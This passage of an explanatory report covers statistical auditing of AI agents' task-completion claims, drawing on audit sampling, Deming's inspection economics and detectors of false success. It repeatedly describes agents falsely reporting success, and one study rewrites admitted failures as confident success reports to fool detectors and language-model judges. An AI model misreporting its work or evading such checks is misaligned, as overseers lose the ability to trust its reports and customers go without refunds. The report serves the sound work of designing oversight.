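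This would lead the company to underestimate false refunds. If its model caught 90% of planted failures but only 60% of real ones, the company would estimate 39 false refunds from the 84 flags, when the better estimate was 59. Actual false completions from earlier months make more realistic test cases than planted ones. They should come from careful random checks, because customers' complaints and the model's own flags over-represent failures that are easy to notice.

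### Checkers that share the agent's blind spots

Suppose the company's policy is to refund delivery charges on faulty goods, and the agent misreads it and refunds only the price of the goods. A checker that runs on the same model may misread the policy too and pass the agent's claim of success.

Adding more checkers and taking a majority vote doesn't reliably correct for their mistakes, because models' errors overlap. The comparison of two searches showed this overlap, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* finds more of it between models that are accurate or share a base architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model, a majority vote of all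 15 was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Testing a checker on planted failures also overstates its sensitivity if the planted cases leave out shared errors. Suppose half of the false refunds come from rejected payments and half from misread policy. If the checker catches 95% of the rejected payments but only 25% of the misreadings, its true sensitivity is 60%. A test using only rejected payments would estimate it at 95%.

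A checker can catch an agent's false reports even when both run on the same model. Sun and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash for both the agents and the checker, and the checker rejected about 80% of the agents' false completion reports. It had evidence that the agents hadn't considered, such as the contents of a file after an edit. Independent evidence may therefore matter more than a different model when the records show the failure.

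It won't help when both models see the right records but misunderstand what the customer asked for. To find these cases, a person has to check a random sample of the claims that the checker passed, reading the original request and policy without the agent's summary of either. If the misses share a cause, the company can write a rule for it, such as comparing every refund for faulty goods with the full amount the customer paid.

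## Directing checks towards costly and suspicious claims

In a simple random sample, a $20 record update is as likely to be checked as a $5,000 data migration. If the company checked 191 of its 12,000 monthly claims this way, only about 8 would be migrations, although migrations account for 79% of the money at stake. Before checking any claims, the company knows how much each could cost and how suspicious it looks, and it can use this information to choose a better sample.

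### Sampling dollars instead of claims

Monetary-unit sampling, which grew out of Kenneth Stringer's plan for Haskins & Sells, gives each dollar at stake the same chance of selection. The company has $3.18 million at stake each month. Suppose its tolerable loss, the largest total loss from undetected false completions that it will accept, is $50,000 a month, and it wants 95% confidence of staying below that. By the rule of three, n clean checks give an upper bound of 3/n of the total:

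n = 3 × $3,180,000 / $50,000 = 191

That is one check for every $16,667 at stake.

To draw the sample, the company lists its claims with a running total of their dollar values. It picks a random starting point in the first $16,667, then checks the claim at that point and at every $16,667 after it. If the list begins with migrations and the starting point is $9,000, the company first checks the second migration, then the sixth, where the running total passes $25,667. A claim worth $16,667 or more is always selected, so auditors examine such items separately, according to the National Academies Press report.

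| Type of task | Total at stake | Chance that any one claim is checked | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record updates | $180,000 | 0.12% | 11 |
| Refunds | $500,000 | 1.2% | 30 |
| Data migrations | $2,500,000 | 30% | 150 |

The sample gives about the same protection whichever kind of claim causes the loss. A $50,000 loss could come from 10 failed migrations, 250 false refunds or 2,500 false record updates. If the list is in random order, the sample has a 3% chance of missing all 10 migrations in the first case, and about a 5% chance of missing all 250 refunds in the second or all 2,500 updates in the third. A simple random sample would need about 3,100 checks for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 10 migrations.

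Certainty would require far more checks. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* that an auditor who allows no uncertainty should examine the largest items first and stop when the rest are too small to matter. This company would have to check every migration, every refund and 6,500 record updates, or 9,500 claims in all.

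The 191 checks are enough only if they find no false claims. A single false claim whose full value is lost would raise the upper bound to about $78,000. To allow for one and still stay under $50,000, the company would need about 300 checks. If 4% of claims were false, as assumed earlier, a sample of 191 would contain seven or eight false ones, and the upper bound would almost certainly exceed the limit. That would be the right result, because the company would be losing $127,200 a month.

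The bound assumes that no false claim can cost the company more than the dollar amount listed for it, and a claim listed at zero is never selected. Suppose an agent claims to have updated a record, and the update changes a label that another program uses to select databases for deletion. If the company listed this claim at $20, it would be among the least likely to be checked, even though an error could destroy a database. The company should therefore list each claim at the most the company could plausibly lose if the claim were false, and separately sample any claims listed at zero.

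### Partial losses and the Stringer bound

Some failures cost less than the full amount at stake. If the company can repair a $5,000 migration for $1,250, it loses 25% of the amount, a share that auditors call the taint. The Stringer bound takes these partial losses into account:

upper bound = total at stake × [u₀ + (u₁ − u₀)t₁ + (u₂ − u₁)t₂ + …]

Here u₀, u₁ and u₂ are the exact upper bounds on the error rate after finding zero, one or two errors, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the taints, with the largest first. Suppose the company's 191 checks find a refund that lost its full $200 and the migration above. The values of u are 1.56%, 2.46% and 3.26%, so the bound is:

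$3,180,000 × [1.56% + 0.90% × 1 + 0.80% × 0.25] = about $85,000

Treating both failures as total losses would give $104,000. The best estimate is only about $21,000.

The Stringer bound is usually too high because its first term, u₀, treats any errors the sample may have missed as total losses. In *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, Berger, Chiodini and Zenga (2020) simulated audits in which 2% of items were overstated. With 100 checks and overstatements of 10% to 30%, the bound was at least as high as the true error in every simulated sample, rather than in the intended 95%. It averaged 3.9 times the paper's benchmark, which a good bound should be close to. With overstatements of 50% to 70%, it averaged twice the benchmark. An auditor who uses such a high bound may reject sound accounts.

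Statisticians have proposed several replacements:

- The multinomial bound sorts errors by the number of cents lost per dollar, then finds the highest average loss compatible with the sample. In the National Academies Press report's example of 100 checks and one 25% loss, it gives 2.99% of the total, compared with 3.38% for Stringer. The calculation becomes unwieldy with many errors.
- Bayesian bounds add a prior. After 100 clean checks, one by Cox and Snell gives 1.2%, compared with 2.95% for Stringer, but the result depends heavily on the prior.
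- Berger and colleagues recommend an empirical likelihood bound, which adapts to the pattern of errors in the sample. In the simulation with small overstatements, it averaged 1.2 times the benchmark. It doesn't work on a clean sample, though, and when a tenth of the errors were total losses, it covered the true error only 86% of the time.

Shekhar and colleagues offer a method that remains valid even if the auditor looks at the results after every check. It bets against each possible value of the total error, in a game like the one described earlier, and rules out a value once the bets against it have multiplied the stake by 20.

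If every false completion loses its full value, all the taints are 1 and the Stringer bound is the exact bound applied to dollars. The company therefore needs to replace the Stringer bound only if partial losses are common.

### The auditors' risk model

Auditors often do less sampling when they have other reasons to trust the accounts. Their risk model multiplies three risks:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

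Inherent risk is the chance that false completions would cost the company more than $50,000 in a month if it had no controls. Control risk is the chance that its controls, such as a program that looks for rejected payments, fail to prevent or catch such a loss. Detection risk is the chance that the sample then misses the loss.

The plan with 191 checks sets inherent risk and control risk at 100% and detection risk at 5%. If the controls would stop half of such losses, detection risk could rise to 10% and 147 checks would be enough. If inherent risk were also 50%, detection risk could rise to 20% and 103 checks would be enough. The PCAOB publishes a table of such trade-offs but warns that the model isn't meant as a complete mathematical formula.

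Multiplying average risks gives the right answer only if the risks are independent, which they often aren't. The Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000) describes two firms with identical controls, one of which is inherently riskier. The same controls are more likely to let a material error through at the riskier firm, so an auditor should rate its control risk higher. Agents and their controls may also fail together, for instance when both misread the refund policy.

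Suppose half of all months are easy, with inherent and control risks of 20% each, and half are hard, with both at 80%. Each risk averages 50%, and multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance that a large loss gets past the controls. The true chance is 4% in easy months and 64% in hard ones, which averages 34%. To keep audit risk at 5%, the company therefore needs 122 checks, not the 103 it would calculate from the 25% figure.

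Auditors may already allow for this. Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, asked 124 auditors to rate eight cases and found that the auditors' ratings of inherent and control risk were positively correlated. This suggests that auditors don't treat the two risks as independent, though it doesn't show that they adjust by the right amount.

Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, makes a different objection, which applies even if the risks are independent. The product is the chance that a large error exists and everyone misses it. An auditor about to approve the accounts needs to know how likely a large error is, given that nobody has found one. In one of Leslie's examples, inherent risk is 75% and the later safeguards together miss 3% of large errors, so the product is 2.25%. But the chance that there was no large error to begin with is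 only 25%. Among audits that find nothing, the share with a large error is therefore:

2.25% / (2.25% + 25%) = 8.3%

To bring this down to 3%, the auditor would need a sample more than twice as large as the simple product suggests.

The company should therefore be cautious about using trust in its controls as a reason to check less. It would first need to measure how often the controls miss false completions, especially in the kinds of task where its agents fail most.

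### Dividing checks between groups

Monetary-unit sampling divides checks according to the money at stake. If the company can also roughly estimate the false-completion rate in each group of claims, it can divide the checks to estimate total losses as precisely as possible.

Let group h contain N claims, of which a share p are false and lose L dollars each. The loss per claim then has a standard deviation of S = L√(p(1 − p)). Ignoring the small correction for finite groups, n checks in each group give an estimated total with a variance of:

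Σ (N_h S_h)² / n_h

Adding one check to a group reduces the variance by about (N_h S_h / n_h)². If this reduction is larger in one group than in another, moving a check there improves the estimate. The best division makes the reductions equal, so the number of checks in each group is proportional to N_h S_h. This is called Neyman allocation. If checks cost more in some groups than in others, the company also divides each group's share by the square root of the cost of a check in that group.

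When every group has the same false-completion rate, Neyman allocation simply follows the money at stake. Suppose instead that 1% of record updates, 4% of refunds and 10% of migrations are false, for a total loss of $271,800. With 191 checks, the three approaches compare as follows:

| | Same share of every group | In proportion to dollars | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record updates checked | 143 | 11 | 4 |
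| Refunds checked | 40 | 30 | 22 |
| Migrations checked | 8 | 150 | 165 |
| Standard error of estimated loss | $263,500 | $54,500 | $52,900 |

Nearly all the improvement here comes from taking the money into account, so the company loses almost nothing by ignoring the guessed rates.

Both of the better allocations give little information about record updates. Even if all 11 checks were clean, the upper bound on the false-completion rate would be 24%, or more than 2,000 updates. The company may accept this as a financial risk, but it would want to know if a fifth of its customer records were wrong. It should set a minimum number of checks for each group. In an example from the PCAOB, 60 clean items support an error rate below 5%. A minimum of 60 would add 49 record updates and 30 refunds to the 191 checks. The European Commission's *Guidance on sampling methods for audit authorities* (2013)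 also provides for extra samples when the main one covers too little of a high-risk area.

To catch failures rather than estimate how common they are, the company should rank claims by expected loss, which is the chance that a claim is false times the cost if it is. A migration claim with a 1% chance of being false and a cost of $5,000 has an expected loss of $50. It should rank above a refund claim with a 20% chance of being false and a cost of $200, which has an expected loss of $40.

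### Flagging suspicious claims

To rank claims this way, the company needs a measure of how suspicious each one is. Advani built a simple detector for the customer-service runs. It counts words and pairs of words in each transcript and learns from past runs which ones tend to accompany false success. The most informative included "has been", "successfully" and "refund of". The detector takes about a millisecond per run, so it could score the company's 12,000 claims in about 15 seconds. A language-model judge that took four seconds per claim would need 13 hours if it scored them one at a time.

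| Share of runs flagged | Share of false successes caught | Share of flagged runs that were false successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

The best judge caught 13% of false successes by flagging 10% of runs. Advani compares this with the detector's 72%, which isn't quite fair because the figures imply that the two were tested on runs with different shares of false successes. About 7% of the detector's runs were false successes, so a perfect detector could have caught them all by flagging 10% of runs. In the judge's test set the share was almost half, so even a perfect judge would have caught only about 21% of them. But the judge's hit and false-alarm rates imply that it would have caught only about 16% on the detector's mix of runs, so the detector was still much better.

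The 72% is probably too high for unfamiliar work. It fits Advani's easier test, in which the detector had trained on other runs of the same tasks and had an AUROC of 0.94, where guessing scores 0.5. The AUROC fell to 0.83 on tasks that were not in the training data. It fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when Advani trained detectors on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse.

A company can recover much of this loss by labelling some of its own runs. Adding 100 false successes and 100 admitted failures from the new domain to the training data raised the simplest detector's AUROC from 0.69 to 0.83. A more complex detector, based on decision trees, got worse with the same examples, probably because it fitted them too closely.

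Advani also reports an AUROC of 0.95 on AppWorld, but that test, like the judges' test there, only compared false successes with admitted failures. A company can already tell the two apart by reading the status the agent recorded.

Rewording an agent's final message can also change the detector's verdict. Advani took 50 runs in which the agent had admitted failure, then used GPT-4o to rewrite the final message as a confident report of success. The tool calls stayed the same, but the detector's verdict changed in 10 of the 50 cases. The verdicts of two language-model judges changed at a similar rate, in 11 of 45 cases each.

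*Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) uses a signal that depends less on the agent's wording. A second, smaller model reads the request and the agent's proposed action, and the signal is the probability that this model assigns either to the action or to the answer that the action is correct. On difficult coding problems, with a large second model instead of a small one, the signal had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's own stated confidence. The method failed on tau2-bench, the source of Advani's customer-service runs, because most errors there are omissions. It might catch a refund for the wrong amount, but it can't score a refund that the agent never tried to issue.

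### Why flagged claims can't give the overall rate

Suppose 100 of the company's 2,500 refunds are false, and a detector flags 250 refunds, including 70 of the false ones. Only 28% of the flagged refunds are false, compared with 50% in Advani's test, because false claims are rarer here. If reviewers check all 250, they will catch 70 false refunds but won't know how many there are in total. The 28% rate among flagged refunds is far above the true overall rate of 4%. Dividing 70 by 2,500 gives 2.8%, which is only a minimum because it counts all 2,250 unflagged refunds as sound.

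The total number of false refunds can't be estimated from the flagged refunds alone, because the estimate depends on what share of false refunds the detector catches in this company's work. Dividing the 70 by the detector's published catch rate of 72% gives 97, which happens to be close, but a catch rate of 35% would give 200.

US tax auditors have the same problem. The IRS randomly audits about 15,000 returns a year to estimate unpaid tax, and separately audits returns that look likely to owe more. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a collaboration with the IRS, used past random audits to test whether one programme could do both jobs. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted underpayment and using a model to estimate the rest collected plenty of money, but the estimates of total underpayment were substantially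 biased. Adding even a few random audits greatly reduced the bias, though it didn't guarantee an unbiased estimate.

### Adding a random floor

The company can get a valid overall rate by also checking a random floor, which is a minimum random sample from every group, including the claims that look safe. It needs to know each claim's chance of selection so that it can weight the results by the inverse of that chance. Suppose it checks half of the flagged refunds and one in 15 of the others:

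| Group | Refunds | Checked | Found false | Each counts as | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 250 | 125 | 35 | 2 | 70 |
| Unflagged | 2,250 | 150 | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| All | 2,500 | 275 | 37 | | 100 |

The estimated rate is 4%, whereas dividing 37 by 275 would give 13.5%. The estimate of 100 has a standard error of about 22, and nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from the unflagged group.

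The company can divide the same 275 checks in other ways, depending on whether it cares more about catching false refunds or counting them:

| Flagged refunds checked | Unflagged refunds checked | False refunds caught, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distinction: 275 chosen at random | | 11 | 28 |
| 83 (Neyman allocation) | 192 | 26 | 20 |
| 125 | 150 | 37 | 22 |
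| 250 | 25 | 70 | 51 |

Checking 125 flagged and 150 unflagged refunds catches more than three times as many false ones as a simple random sample and gives a more precise estimate. Checking every flagged refund catches nearly twice as many as that split, but leaves too few checks of unflagged refunds for a useful estimate. A company that wants to check every flagged refund should therefore pay for more random checks of unflagged ones.

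The floor also shows when the detector has stopped working. If a new model words its closing messages differently and the detector's flags become no better than chance, 4% of unflagged refunds will be false. The 150 checks would then find six false refunds on average instead of two. One month of checks can't reliably show the difference, but a few months together probably would.

With more than two levels of suspicion, the company can vary the chance of selection more gradually. Henderson and colleagues sort tax returns into bins by predicted underpayment, draw bins with higher predictions more often, and pick a return at random within each bin. Because they know every return's chance of selection, their estimate of total underpayment is unbiased. The method brought in about as much money as the alternatives, but its estimates varied more. To limit that variation, they can set a minimum chance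 of drawing each bin, since a return with a tiny chance of selection would otherwise get a very large weight in the estimate.

Shekhar and colleagues also use suspicion scores in their audit method. Scores that predict the errors well can guide the selection and narrow the range of possible totals. If the scores are unrelated to the errors, the method adapts to ignore them. The results are valid in both cases.

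The random floor also provides training data for the detector. If the company trains it only on flagged claims, the training data will leave out the failures the detector misses. The IRS trains its main risk score on its random audits, not its targeted ones. The company's 275 checks find about 37 false refunds a month, so collecting the 100 that Advani's simplest detector needed to adapt to a new domain would take nearly three months. Only about two a month would come from the unflagged group, so the company should give those more weight in training.

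## Setting the oversight budget

The company can now divide a given number of checks between its groups of claims, but it still has to decide how many checks to buy. W. Edwards Deming, a statistician famous for teaching quality control to Japanese manufacturers, thought it was nearly always best to check everything or nothing, which would mean that most sampling plans waste money.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

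Let p be the false-completion rate, k₁ the cost of checking one claim, and k₂ the loss from one undetected false completion. In *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, Deming (1989) recommends checking everything if p is above k₁/k₂ and nothing if p is below it.

Checking a claim costs k₁. Leaving it unchecked costs k₂ if the claim is false, or pk₂ on average. Somebody has to redo the failed work in either case, so that cost cancels out. If the company checks a random share f of its claims, the average cost per claim is:

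f × k₁ + (1 − f) × p × k₂

The cost is linear in f, so it is lowest when the company checks either nothing or everything. The two options cost the same when p = k₁/k₂, the break-even rate.

Deming met a manufacturer that tested every integrated circuit it bought for its televisions, at 30 cents each. Replacing a faulty circuit later cost about $30, so testing them all would have saved money only if more than 1% were faulty. Only one or two in 10,000 were. The manufacturer wasted nearly $18 per television on the tests, almost 10% of the television's manufacturing cost.

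Deming sometimes overstates the case against sampling. In another example, a test costs $24, a missed defect costs $780 and 2% of parts are defective. He claims that sampling under Military Standard 105 would cost twice the minimum. But by his own formula, testing nothing costs $15.60 a part and testing everything costs $24, so a sampling plan could cost at most 54% more than the minimum.

The rule relies on several assumptions:

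- The failure rate is stable, or at least stays on one side of the break-even rate.
- A check finds every failure.
- Every missed failure costs the same.
- A final test catches any product with a defective part before it leaves the factory.

Agents' work often has no final test, so a customer may be the first to discover a missing refund. That means k₂ has to include any lost goodwill, which makes it harder to estimate than a factory's repair costs.

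In 1994 two statisticians proved a more general version of the rule, in which checking all items or none is cheapest whenever items fail independently at the same rate and the total cost is a sum of item costs, each calculated the same way. This holds for a wide class of inspection plans, even if the checks make independent errors. They also gave examples where sampling is best, either because the costs have a different structure or because the result for one item carries information about others.

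### Mood's theorem

In 1943 Alexander Mood proved that when a process is stable, a bad sample is not a warning about the rest of the batch, which is the usual defence of sampling. Suppose the company knows that each refund claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. If a reviewer checks 150 of 2,500 claims and finds nine false instead of the expected three, the other 2,350 still contain 47 false claims on average, the same as if the reviewer had found none.

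Deming concludes that for a stable process, an acceptance plan is no better than a coin toss at deciding which batches to check in full, and it costs more.

If the number of defects varies less between batches than chance would produce, more defects in the sample suggest fewer in the rest of the batch. Deming borrows an example with 20 machines, one of which makes only defective items. If each batch contains one item from each machine, it always has exactly one defect. An inspector who finds that defect in the sample knows that the rest of the batch has none.

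Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calculates how little sampling helps when a supplier is very reliable. Suppose a factory has received a million parts, three of them defective, and now receives another 1,000. If the supplier hasn't changed, the new batch has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. To raise that to 99.9%, the factory would have to check 760 of the 1,000 parts and find no defects.

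### When sampling pays

Mood's theorem assumes that the company already knows the rate of false claims and that the rate doesn't change. If the company doesn't know the rate, finding nine false claims in a sample of 150 is evidence that the rate is higher than 2%, and therefore that the other 2,350 claims include more than 47 false ones.

Few processes are stable enough for the theorem to apply. Deming argued in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975) that a manufacturing process has a stable failure rate only after people work to achieve it. In *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, Hald (1978) reports from experience that the failure rate usually varies from batch to batch, and that sooner or later every process goes out of control for a while. If that never happened, Hald says, a producer whose normal quality was good enough should accept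 every batch unchecked. He justifies the cost of sampling as protection against the bad periods. An AI agent's failure rate can change overnight with a new model, so the company needs this protection too.

Deming tells buyers never to be without information, and says that only someone who is sure of the failure rate may skip inspection. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) likewise explains that under "no inspection" a buyer still checks enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. In practice, then, Deming's rule allows a minimum rate of random checks.

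Critics add that few companies have the figures the rule requires. Puntel (1995), in *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, a thesis about a maker of car air conditioning compressors, points out that a company has to inspect a fair number of parts to estimate p, and has to repeat the inspection because p may change. Puntel also objects that Mood's theorem would rule out the control charts Deming recommends, which plot sample results over time. But the theorem assumes that the process is stable, and Deming uses the charts to find out whether it is.

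Sampling can also be worthwhile because it leads to repairs. Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, distinguishes studies that count what is in a batch from studies that guide improvements to the process. Mood's theorem concerns only the batch. If a sample of refunds leads the company to fix a faulty payment tool, the company benefits every month afterwards. Checks may also help by changing how agents behave.

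Even so, some companies need to check everything for years. In 1985 Papadakis examined several manufacturing cases where full inspection had saved money, as the rule predicted. In several of these cases full inspection remained necessary indefinitely, although Deming hoped that manufacturers would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting everything.

### What a sample is worth

The value of a sample depends on whether its result could change a decision. Suppose that 1% of refund claims are false in 19 months out of 20, and that a fault raises this to 21% in the other month. The average is 2%, well below the break-even rate of $15/$200, or 7.5%. A company that looks only at the average would check nothing and lose $10,000 a month.

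If it knew which months were bad, it would check every refund in those months and none in the others. This would cost it $5,000 in a good month and $37,500 in a bad one, an average of $6,625. Perfect information is therefore worth $3,375 a month, and no sample can be worth more than that for this decision.

A sample of 50 provides most of that value. Before checking, the chance of a fault is 5%. Bayes' rule updates it:

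- If four of the 50 claims are false, the chance of a fault rises to 24%. The expected rate among the other refunds is 5.8%, so it isn't worth checking them.
- If five are false, the chance rises to 89% and the expected rate to 19%, so the company should check them all.

| Refunds checked first | When the company checks the rest | Average monthly cost of checks and losses |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | $10,000 |
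| 50 | If five or more are false | $7,300 |
| 150 | If 12 or more are false | $8,500 |
| All 2,500 | | $37,500 |

If the rate were a steady 2% instead, the 50 checks would cost $750 and prevent only about $200 in losses. The average rate is the same in both cases, but sampling saves more than it costs only when the rate varies.

*Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Utility Functions* (2025) also chooses the sample size and the number of allowed failures by maximising benefits minus costs. The sample size doesn't have to be exact. For a common type of plan with large batches and a varying failure rate, Hald's formula implies that a sample half or twice the ideal size raises avoidable costs by at most about 14%.

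Deming recommends a simpler set of rules, by Joyce Orsini, for quality that swings unpredictably. They call for checking everything if a missed failure costs at least 1,000 times as much as a check, and nothing if it costs less than ten times as much. In between, they call for checking 200 items, then the rest if any of the 200 is defective. A false refund costs about 13 times as much as a check, so the company would start with 200. But if a steady 2% of refunds were false, the 200 would include at least one false refund in 98% of months. The company would then usually check everything, spending $37,500 to prevent $10,000 in losses. A limit based on the break-even rate suits refunds much better.

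### The monthly budget

Suppose repairs have cut the false-completion rate from the 4% assumed earlier to 2% in every group. At $15 a check, the company should check every migration. For record updates and refunds, it needs only a random floor. With 300 record updates and 150 refunds, and assuming for now that reviewers make no mistakes, the budget is:

| Type of task | Break-even rate | Claims checked | Cost of checks | Expected loss from unchecked claims |
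|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record updates | 75% | 300 of 9,000 | $4,500 | $3,480 |
| Refunds | 7.5% | 150 of 2,500 | $2,250 | $9,400 |
| Data migrations | 0.3% | All 500 | $7,500 | $0 |
| All | | 950 | $14,250 | $12,880 |

Without any checks, the company would lose $63,600 a month. The plan prevents $50,720 of that, nearly all of it by checking migrations.

The company would make the same choices at any common rate between 0.3% and 7.5%, so Puntel's objection that nobody knows p accurately matters little here. Before it stopped checking every migration, the company would need to show that the rate is below 0.3%. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 1,000 checks without a failure. That is two full months of migrations, and the company would have to start again after changing the agent.

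Checking the 300 record updates is harder to justify. It costs $4,500 and prevents $120 in losses. Checking the rest would be worthwhile only if three-quarters of the updates were false, which is implausible. The sample checks are therefore worth their cost only if they lead to repairs. If a fault raised the share of false updates from 2% to 22%, the company would lose an extra $36,000 a month. Catching such a fault three months sooner would save $108,000, enough to pay for about two years of these checks.

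A smaller floor would catch a fault that large. With 60 checks, the reviewer would find about 13 false updates instead of the usual one, and the company would save $3,600 a month. The main reason to check 300 is to get a useful estimate of the false update rate in ordinary months. Finding six false updates in 300 gives a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%, while finding one in 60 gives an interval of nearly 0% to 9%.

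### Reserves for bad months and careful checks

If 12 or more of the 150 sampled refunds are false, the company should check the other 2,350, which costs $35,250. If this happens in one month out of 20, the average cost is about $1,760 a month, but the company needs the full $35,250 in the month it happens.

The company also needs enough people to do those 2,350 checks, about two and a half times the ordinary monthly total of 950. Deming warned that plans like this create an uneven workload, and that a production manager who is short of parts may take them without waiting for inspection. A support manager with a queue of angry customers could do the same with refunds. The company should therefore arrange in advance who will do the extra checks.

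The budget also has to cover careful checks of the reviewers' work. Each month 2% of the 500 migrations, or ten, are false completions. If reviewers miss two of them, the company loses $10,000 that was budgeted as savings. Suppose a careful check by a second person costs $45. Fifty such checks a month, including some on planted or past failures, would cost $2,250.

Missed failures also raise the break-even rate, which becomes k₁ / (sensitivity × k₂) if there are no false alarms. This undermines one of Deming's own examples. A bank can check a transaction for 25 cents, a missed error costs $500 to correct, and one transaction in 1,000 contains an error. The break-even rate is one in 2,000, so Deming recommends checking everything. But he also says that a reviewer may find only half of the errors. That would raise the break-even rate to one in 1,000, the same as the error rate, so checking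 everything would only break even.

With both reserves, the company's budget comes to about $18,300 a month:

| Item | Average monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Ordinary checks | $14,250 |
| Careful checks | $2,250 |
| Full refund checks after a bad sample | $1,760 |
| Total | $18,260 |

### When checks become cheaper

If a language model can check a refund for 50 cents, the break-even rate appears to fall from 7.5% to 0.25%, so the company should check every refund.

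That calculation leaves out missed failures and false alarms. The model described earlier catches 70% of false refunds and wrongly flags 2% of true ones. Running it on all 2,500 refunds would cost $1,250, and having people confirm its 84 flags at $15 each would cost another $1,260. It would catch 35 of the 50 false refunds, preventing $7,000 in losses. Checking every refund would therefore save more than it costs, but the break-even point is a false refund rate of about 0.6%, more than twice what the earlier calculation gave.

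For record updates, the true break-even rate is about 21%, well above the apparent 2.5%, because having a person confirm each flag costs $15 and prevents a loss of only $20. The company could avoid that cost by letting software correct the record automatically, provided a wrong correction does little harm.

Once the model checks every refund, the company should use its random sample to check the model. If 2% of refunds are false, a person who checks 150 of the refunds the model passed will find about one that is false. If a new fault that the model can't detect makes 20% of refunds false, the same sample will contain about 30. The company would spend $4,760 a month on refund checks and still lose about $2,800, for a total of about $7,600, compared with $11,650 with only the random floor.

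Before it replaces human checks with automated ones, the company should compare the two on the same claims. Deming suggests running both methods on 200 items. The saving is the difference in checking costs, minus what the company loses when the cheaper method passes failures or rejects good items. If the result is unclear, he would test another 200 or 400, and keep the trusted method if doubt remains. For refunds, the company should again add past failures, because a random sample of 200 would contain only about four failures.

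A cheap check can also show which claims need an expensive one. In Deming's example, the trusted test costs $1.20 and the cheap one costs 10 cents. The buyer sets the cheap test strictly enough that it never passes a bad part, and uses the trusted test on the 40% it rejects. This cuts the cost of testing by 62 cents a part, or about half.

If a 50-cent check sent 40% of migrations to a person, the company would save $4,250 a month. But each missed failure would cost $5,000. With ten failed migrations a month, the check would have to catch more than 91.5% of them for the company to save money overall. Until the company has good evidence that it does so, people should continue to check every migration.

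### How wrong the loss estimates can be

Unlike the cost of a check, the loss from a missed failure is not easy to measure. Baudin says that most of this loss is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to express as a number. Deming thought nobody could put a dollar value on an unhappy customer. Puntel warns that the same analyst can get completely different results by including slightly different costs, and may be tempted to overestimate the loss, so that full inspection becomes routine.

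The company can partly avoid the problem by calculating how large the loss would have to be to change the decision. At $15 a check and a 2% false-completion rate, full checking pays if a missed failure costs more than $15/0.02, or $750. This gives each estimate a margin for error:

- The $5,000 estimate for migrations could be more than six times too high, and the company should still check them all.
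- The $200 estimate for refunds would have to be nearly four times too low before full checking paid.
- The $20 estimate for record updates would have to be more than 37 times too low.

The decision is closest for refunds. Suppose each customer who leaves over a promised refund that never arrived costs the company $2,000. Checking every refund claim would then save money if more than about 28% of the affected customers left. The company could look up how many left after past failures, which would be more useful than settling whether a false refund claim costs $180 or $220.

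The threshold also depends on the false-completion rate. At 4% it falls to $375, and at 0.5% it rises to $3,000. Full checking could become worthwhile if the agents get worse and the loss estimate for refunds is too low, even if neither problem would be enough alone.

### Presenting the choice

Whoever approves the money needs to see what each option would cost in a bad month as well as in a steady one. This table includes both the checks and the remaining losses, but leaves out the careful checks:

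| Option | Cost of planned checks | Total at a steady 2% | Total if a fault makes 21% of refunds false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | $63,600 | $158,600 |
| Check every migration | $7,500 | $21,100 | $116,100 |
| Also check 300 record updates and 150 refunds | $14,250 | $27,130 | $52,980 |
| Check everything | $180,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 |

In a steady month, checking only the migrations is cheapest, as Deming's rule predicts. The random checks add about $6,000 to that month's total but save more than $63,000 in the bad month. A manager who sees only the steady-month column will probably want to cut them.

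Nobody knows exactly how often such a fault will occur, but the company can calculate how often it would have to occur for the checks to pay for themselves. The 150 refund checks cost $1,650 more than they save in a month without the fault and save $67,500 in a month with it, so they are worthwhile if the fault occurs in more than about one month in 42. The company can compare that rate with its record of past outages and model changes. It should justify the checks of record updates separately, because they depend on a different kind of fault.

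The expected losses should come with a range. If three of the 150 checked refunds are false, the best estimate of the loss from the unchecked refunds is $9,400, but the 95% interval runs from about $2,000 to $27,000. An approver who sees only the first figure may think something has gone wrong when the next month's estimate is $16,000.

The request should also show how much money a repair would save. Even with the plan in place, cutting the false-completion rate from 2% to 1% would reduce losses from unchecked claims by about $6,400 a month. If an engineer could do that in a few weeks, the repair might be a better investment than more checks.

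Finally, the approver should authorise the $35,250 for full refund checks in advance and name the person who can spend it. Otherwise the company may find 30 false refunds in its sample and then spend two weeks deciding whether it can afford to look for the other 495.

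## When agents' behaviour responds to being checked

The budget assumed that 2% of claims are false however many the company checks. That is safe to assume for manufactured parts, which don't get worse when nobody inspects them. But people respond to inspection, and models trained on rewards may too. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, use this difference to separate quality control, which has no strategic adversary, from inspection games, where an inspector with limited resources faces someone with a reason to break the rules. According to Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, the theory began with arms control in the 1960s. It now also covers tax audits and ticket checks on trains.

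### The inspection game

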